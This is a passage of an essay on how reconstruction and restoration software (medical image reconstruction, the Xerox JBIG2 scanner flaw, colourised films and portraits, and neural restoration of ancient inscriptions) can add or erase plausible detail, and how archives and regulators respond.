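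They suggest using such counts to decide how far hospitals can lower the dose, but the liver study shows why this could be dangerous. The radiologists marked 25 false lesions on conventional images at the standard dose and 20 on learned images at the lowest dose, where they missed more than half of the small real lesions. A limit on false lesions alone would therefore have allowed the lowest dose. Some of the proposed tests would also detect missing lesions, but Xia and colleagues treat this as interference that researchers should remove. It would be better to report both results separately. Ursprung and colleagues already define hallucination in MRI as the addition or removal of realistic details.

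### Clearance and monitoring

Hospitals already use these products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared GE HealthCare's Precision DL, Siemens's Deep Resolve for MRI, and SubtlePET, which removes noise from PET scans. All the major MRI scanner makers sell learned reconstruction. The FDA usually clears such software on the ground that it is as safe and effective as a product already on the market, without requiring proof that patients do better.

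In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. It recommends testing a product's diagnostic accuracy and managing its risks from development to use in hospitals. Xia and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the draft didn't mention hallucination and that nobody required radiology departments to monitor their AI continuously. The American College of Radiology had started a voluntary programme, Assess-AI, partly hoping to influence future law. The European Union's marking rule exempts technical reconstruction inside medical devices.

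These studies found false vessels and missing tumours in research images, so they show that software can make such errors but not how often the errors injure patients. Injuries would be hard to trace, so a low number of reports would be weak evidence of safety. A false lesion may lead to a second scan that finds nothing. Doctors may discover an erased tumour months later, when they can no longer tell whether the software removed it or it had been too small to detect.

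Ursprung and colleagues recommend steps that would make errors easier to find. Hospitals could initially take conventional images alongside the learned ones, note in each report when they used learned reconstruction, and watch whether biopsies begin to find less cancer. They could also store the scanner's raw measurements, so that another program could reconstruct a doubtful scan without the patient having to return.

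## Restored photographs, films and documents in archives

A hospital that keeps a scanner's raw measurements can reconstruct a doubtful scan years later with better software. Archives keep originals for much the same reason, but they can't predict who will consult the originals or what those people will want to know.

Harry Burton photographed the excavation of Tutankhamun's tomb in the 1920s, and Howard Carter used the pictures in his lectures, publications and exhibitions. Watkins and Williams (2025) report in *Colourised histories, reading digital/analogue photography and film archives now* that the historian Christina Riggs has since drawn attention to an unnamed Egyptian archaeologist who appears in one of them working with Carter.

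Suppose software had enlarged that photograph and built the man's features from other people's faces. Viewers interested in the treasure would have lost nothing, but a researcher trying to identify him from family albums might rule out the right man because the software had changed his nose. Unmarked infill can therefore damage a record before it deceives anyone, because later readers can't tell which questions they can still use the picture to answer.

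### The scanner that changed numbers

An archive can acquire invented detail without any generative model. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the German computer scientist David Kriesel describes scanning a building plan on a Xerox office machine in July 2013 and noticing that a large room was marked with a smaller floor area than the room next to it. According to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*, the scan had changed 21.11 to 14.13.

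Kriesel had switched off text recognition, so the machine was only supposed to save a picture of the page. It used JBIG2, an image format designed for scanned text. A printed page repeats the same characters many times, so software can save space by storing each character once.

1. It cuts the page into small patches, such as single characters.
2. It groups the patches that look alike.
3. It stores one patch from each group and reuses it wherever a member of the group appeared.
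4. In the lossless version, it also stores the differences between the reused patch and each original, and uses them to correct the copy.

Suppose a small 6 fills a patch of 10 by 14 pixels and differs from an 8 in only six of the 140. Software that groups patches differing in fewer than eight pixels would put the 6 with the 8s and show an 8 in its place. Storing the six differences would allow the software to restore the 6, but Xerox seems to have left out this correction.

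The scanner had recorded the 6 clearly enough to read and the software discarded it, so the false 8 was not strictly infill. It was just as plausible as a generated digit, though, because it was a genuine scan of an 8 from the same document, in the right typeface and as sharp as the digits around it. When software compresses a photograph too heavily, viewers can usually see from smears and blocks that something is missing, but here a reader had to know what the number should have been. Kriesel's other early example, a 65 that had become an 85, was noticed because the figures in that table normally rose from one line to the next.

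Scanning the page again was not a reliable check either. One machine made the same errors every time, while another produced different wrong numbers on each of three runs.

Xerox first told customers to use the factory setting for higher quality, and pointed to warnings in its manuals about character substitution. Kriesel then reproduced the fault at that setting. On 12 August Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old software bug, and ten days later it released the first patches. Kriesel estimates that hundreds of thousands of machines needed them, and Xerox had no central list of the owners.

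The software patches could not repair documents that people had already scanned. Kriesel argues that if a file contains reused image patches, nobody can use it to prove which characters were on the paper, so those image patches have no legal value even if every digit is right. He calls his legal analysis amateurish, but the point about evidence is sound. In March 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archiving.

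### Early film in colour

Kriesel could show that a number was wrong by checking it against the paper plan, but nobody can check the colour of a scarf in a 1916 film this way.

Peter Jackson's *They Shall Not Grow Old* (2018) colourised British footage of the First World War, slowed it to a natural speed and enlarged parts of it. The Imperial War Museum, which holds the footage, co-commissioned the film. The film historian McKernan (2018) objected in *Colouring the past* before the film's release, pointing out that cameramen of the period used orthochromatic film, which responds to blue and green light but not to red.

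Black-and-white film records only a shade of grey at each point, so different mixes of red, green and blue can look the same, even on film that responds to every colour. Orthochromatic film doesn't respond to red, so a pure red scarf and a black one would look equally dark. The colour in a restored image therefore has to come from a prior or from other evidence.

Sometimes other evidence can support a restored detail. Carter's team kept notes on the colours and materials of the objects in the tomb. According to Watkins and Williams, the professional colouriser Jordan Lloyd consulted these notes when he worked on Burton's photographs, and added between four and twenty layers of colour to each object. If a box had been a different colour, the notes would probably have been different too, so its restored colour is a supported inference. There is rarely such a record of the sky over a trench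 on a particular morning. When McKernan finally saw Jackson's film, he complained that the whole war seemed to take place in sunshine. Watkins and Williams also cite scholars who criticised the film for giving the soldiers a uniform skin colour and continuing to marginalise troops from across the British empire.

Denis Shiryaev, who runs a company called Neural Love, made a montage of Lumière brothers films from the first years of cinema. He removed duplicate frames, then used machine learning to colourise and enlarge the pictures, according to The Next Web's *Watch this amazing AI-enhanced montage of Lumière films* (2021). Such videos often contain extra frames as well. If a camera took 15 frames a second and software raises the rate to 60, three of every four frames show moments the camera never photographed.

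Neural Love distinguishes restoration, such as removing scratches, from enhancement, such as adding colour, according to Bunk's *YouTubers are Upscaling the Past to 4K. Historians Want Them to Stop*. In the article, the art historian Emily Mark-FitzGerald objected that colourising encourages people to treat a photograph as a simple window on the past. McKernan, also quoted there, later wrote that he did not want Shiryaev to stop. He said he rather admired the videos, found them "reasonably honest" about the changes made to the originals, and wanted viewers to understand the consequences.

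### Attention and accuracy

Restorers have a good argument that their work brings old footage to more people. Diane Lees, then director of the Imperial War Museum, said that audiences often dismiss film because it is black and white (Jolly, 2018, *Corrosive Colourisation*). Shiryaev calls his videos adaptations, "similar to a modern take on Shakespeare", and says they make people more aware of the originals (Input, *Not everyone loves that YouTubers are upscaling historical footage to 4K*). The originals also stay in the archive. When studios colourised Hollywood films in the 1980s, they worked on video copies and left the black-and-white film untouched.

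The Irish Times' *Colourisation of old images enables greater empathy* argues that a colour version is closer to what people at the time saw, and cites the popularity of such pictures as evidence that they bring viewers closer to history. Popularity is weak evidence of understanding, though it is good evidence of attention. McKernan thinks understanding comes from the effort of watching an old film as its makers left it, but he does not offer a test of that either. Researchers could settle part of the dispute by showing each version to a different group, then comparing what the groups learned and how many people in each went on to look at the originals.

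Another argument for colourising is that the photographers would have used colour if they could. Apollo's *All photographs are products of their time* rejects this assumption because colour photography had existed since the late nineteenth century. McKernan, who also opposes colourising, accepts that the wartime cameramen would have chosen colour. He is probably right, since very little colour film of the war exists, but their wishes aren't evidence of which colours were in front of the camera.

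The case for legibility is stronger when a treatment makes recorded evidence easier to see. Playing a film at the right speed or correcting its contrast can make a soldier's movements and expression much clearer without inventing them or adding colour. One viewer who praised Jackson's film in a comment under McKernan's post put the corrected speed first among its merits.

The dispute also involves commercial releases of films and television programmes that people remember well. In 2024 viewers complained that new 4K versions of James Cameron's *Aliens* and *True Lies* gave actors waxy skin and unnaturally sharp edges. In 2025 viewers of Netflix's high-definition version of *A Different World*, an American sitcom that began in 1987, found distorted faces and garbled lettering in the background. An American standard-definition frame has about 350,000 pixels, and a high-definition frame of the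 same shape has about 1.56 million, so the software had to produce four or five pixels for each one it received. If a production was shot on film, a new scan of the negative may recover real detail, but this is impossible if only a standard-definition tape survives.

### Smiles added to prison portraits

On 9 April 2021 the magazine VICE published an interview with Matt Loughrey, an Irish artist who had colourised portraits of prisoners at Tuol Sleng, also called S-21. The Khmer Rouge murdered thousands of people who passed through this prison in Phnom Penh. Loughrey said he wanted to humanise the victims, according to SBS. The article did not include the original photographs. When readers found them, they saw that some prisoners who smiled in Loughrey's versions were not smiling in the originals.

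VOD English checked the portraits against the museum's archive and found that none of the women who smiled in Loughrey's versions had smiled in the originals, and only one of the men had even a smirk. The Art Newspaper (2021) reported that he may also have added a bloody handprint to a wall. It is unclear whether he made the changes by hand or with software that generates expressions. In the interview, he discussed the smiles as if they had been the prisoners' own.

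He also misdescribed at least one of the dead. The American Historical Association reports that he presented a man he called Bora as a simple farmer, but the family said the man, Khva, had been a teacher. Nobody had asked the family for consent.

Cambodia's culture ministry said the alterations harmed the dignity of the victims and the reality of the country's history, and it considered legal action. Norng Chan Phal, a survivor whom Lloyd quotes, said, "We the victims who entered S-21 never had a chance to smile." VICE withdrew the article within two days.

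VICE apologised for pictures that Loughrey had "manipulated beyond" colourisation, which implied that colour alone would have been acceptable. If someone adds only colour, converting the picture back to grey can restore the original exactly, whereas adding a smile changes the recorded shapes, so the conversion cannot undo it. But Watkins and Williams doubt that colourisation and manipulation are so easy to separate, and mention marks on a face that might be blood or dirt. If a colouriser paints such a mark brown, the grey version will still match the original. In a portrait from a torture centre, the choice between red and brown may decide whether a viewer sees evidence of a beating.

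The museum had put its photographs online less than three months before the article appeared. This made it easy for Loughrey to take them, but it also let readers on the other side of the world expose the smiles as invented within days.

### Ranked guesses for broken inscriptions

Historians who restore ancient inscriptions also fill in missing text, but they have long put their guesses in brackets. Software for this work still largely presents restorations as proposals.

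*Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) introduced Ithaca, a neural network that proposes missing letters in Greek inscriptions, assigns each text to one of 84 regions and estimates its date. The researchers trained it on transcriptions from a collection of 78,608 inscriptions, hiding parts of each text for it to predict from the rest. They tested it by hiding one to ten characters of surviving text.

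Ithaca's first suggestion was exactly right in 61.8 per cent of cases, and its top 20 suggestions included the right answer in 78.3 per cent. A program that printed only the first suggestion would therefore have been wrong in about 38 cases out of 100. In about 16 of those, a historian who saw all 20 would have a chance to find the right answer. For a damaged Athenian decree, Ithaca correctly ranked the word for "alliance" first and listed "assembly" below it as another possibility.

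A single finished picture shows only one answer, gives no probability for it and usually doesn't mark which parts were recorded. A short list also suits text better than images, because grammar and spelling rule out most combinations of letters. A list of 20 entries can cover a large share of the likely answers for a text, but even a few undetermined pixels can have millions of combinations.

Assael and colleagues also tested Ithaca with two graduate students of ancient history. The students restored 25.3 per cent of the gaps correctly when they could search for similar texts, and 71.7 per cent when they also had Ithaca's list. Ithaca alone did worse than the students did with its help, which suggests that they used their own knowledge to correct its ranking. Two students are too few to represent historians, and Assael and colleagues say they did not intend a direct contest between people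 and the machine.

Aeneas, which Google DeepMind developed with several universities, does similar work for Latin. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) reports that for gaps of up to ten characters, its top 20 suggestions included the right answer 73 per cent of the time, or 58 per cent when the length of the gap was unknown. Aeneas also retrieves similar inscriptions, so a historian can read them and judge whether they are a good comparison for the proposed text. Baker and Kanade's face software also chose a matching photograph for every patch, and could in principle have shown viewers which photograph each patch was based on.

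For dates, Aeneas gives a probability for each period. Historians disagree about when the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements was written. Aeneas produced a small peak around 10 to 1 BC and a larger one around AD 10 to 20, which matched the two main theories. A single average date could have fallen between the peaks, in years that neither theory supports.

In a study with 23 historians and 60 inscriptions, the historians found Aeneas's comparisons useful in 90 per cent of cases, according to Scimex's *AI could help us decipher fragmented ancient texts*. Their confidence in key tasks rose by 44 per cent, and their restorations became more accurate.

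### How far to trust the list

A ranked list is useful only if the ranking is good, and the usual tests make that hard to judge. *Stoicheia* (Cullhed and Thörn Cleland, 2026) presents a newer model whose first suggestion was right 74.5 per cent of the time on Ithaca's test inscriptions, against 63.0 per cent for Ithaca and 64.0 per cent for its successor based on Aeneas. On six recently edited inscriptions, which none of the models could have seen in training, the figures fell to 64.4, 48.4 and 53.0 per cent respectively. The gaps were prepared differently in the two tests, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

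Cullhed and Thörn Cleland warn that artificial gaps differ from real damage. They also report no calibration for their model, so an editor can't tell how far to trust its probabilities.

Long gaps are much harder to restore than short ones. In *Apollo Restore*, McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model on everyday documents written on papyrus. Its first suggestion was right 60.3 per cent of the time for gaps of up to ten characters, most of them very short. When they gave every length from one to 20 characters equal weight, accuracy fell to 43.2 per cent, and to 33.2 per cent when the model had no information about a gap's length. They argue that short gaps inflated the scores of earlier systems. That criticism hardly applies to Ithaca's original results, because Assael and colleagues had already given each length equal weight, though only up to ten characters.

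McGovern and colleagues also asked 20 experts to judge restorations of real gaps, where nobody knows what the scribe wrote. They conclude that on the everyday papyri the model's restoration was at least as good as the published editor's in 77 per cent of gaps. Most of that figure comes from the 63 per cent of gaps where the model agreed with the editor, which they automatically counted as successes. Where the two disagreed, the experts preferred the editor's version in 55.2 per cent of judgements and the model's in 16.0 per cent. This is useful evidence that the suggestions are plausible, but an editor and a model can agree on the same wrong word.

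### What happens to the copies

A restored copy does the most harm when the original is lost or much harder to find. The Xerox fault is the clearest documented example of the danger when originals are lost. If an office scanned a page and then shredded it, nobody can tell whether an 8 in the file was originally a 6.

There is less evidence on search results. Watkins and Williams quote Riggs, who wrote in 2021 that one photograph of Carter was the most frequent Google Images result for "Carter Tutankhamun" and that a colourised version had also become ubiquitous. The colourised version was therefore circulating too, but this does not show that it had displaced the original. Watkins and Williams do not count how often enhanced copies outrank originals.

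Restored text has entered training data. Assael and colleagues kept earlier scholars' restorations in the texts they used to train their software, Ithaca. They argue that this is acceptable because Ithaca offers hypotheses, as the scholars did. But an editor could mistake Ithaca's agreement with an old conjecture for independent support when Ithaca was trained on that conjecture.

Cullhed and Thörn Cleland used a language model to repair errors in about 271 million of the 361 million words in their main training collection. They instructed it to discard text it could not repair instead of inventing replacements, but they report no manual check of whether it did. They labelled the repaired text and released it separately from the clean text so that other researchers can leave it out. They also trained ten versions of their own model on different parts of the literary collection, so that for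 any passage, at least one version was not trained on its wording. Even that version may have learned an old conjecture from a commentary or a paraphrase.

Cullhed and Thörn Cleland fear that a fluent restoration could enter the scholarly record and be cited as evidence, although they note that scholars have dealt with conjectures and forgeries since antiquity. For photographs and films, a similar loop, in which invented details feed into later restorations, is also only a fear so far. A program trained on colourised war footage could learn that the skies over the trenches were usually blue, then add blue skies to other films. MIT Open Documentary Lab's *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries* warns that generative AI could "permanently muddy the historical record", but does not measure how much it has done so.

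### Rules for archives and film-makers

The International Federation of Film Archives' code of ethics, quoted by a reader under McKernan's post, allows restorers to complete what is incomplete and to remove the effects of time and wear. It forbids them to change the nature of the original or its makers' intentions. Archives must record the reasons for any debatable decision and make that record available to any researcher. This record is an important safeguard because the permission to "complete what is incomplete" could allow infill.

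The Imperial War Museum allows colourising under conditions that Watkins and Williams describe. For example, a film should change gradually from black and white to colour and give viewers enough context to know that they are seeing "an artistic rendition" of the original. After the Tuol Sleng affair, colourisers published a code of conduct that includes a promise never to deliberately falsify the original work. This would rule out adding the smiles, but not making an honest guess that a sky was blue.

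Stephanie Jenkins, who co-founded the Archival Producers Alliance, found that some documentary producers were already using generative AI to make false historical footage with little or no disclosure, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Archival Producers Alliance*. In September 2024, the Alliance published guidelines that encourage film-makers to use primary sources, as The Hollywood Reporter India's *As Documentary Producers Release Guidelines for Generative AI, a Multi-Year Initiative Begins* reports. For ancient texts, McGovern and colleagues recommend labelling generated restorations as machine-proposed.

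Most of these rules apply when someone first presents the material. A film can open in black and white and fade into colour, as the museum suggests, but a still from the coloured part will show neither the fade nor the explanation. Anyone who later finds that still will need the archive's untouched original to see what changed.
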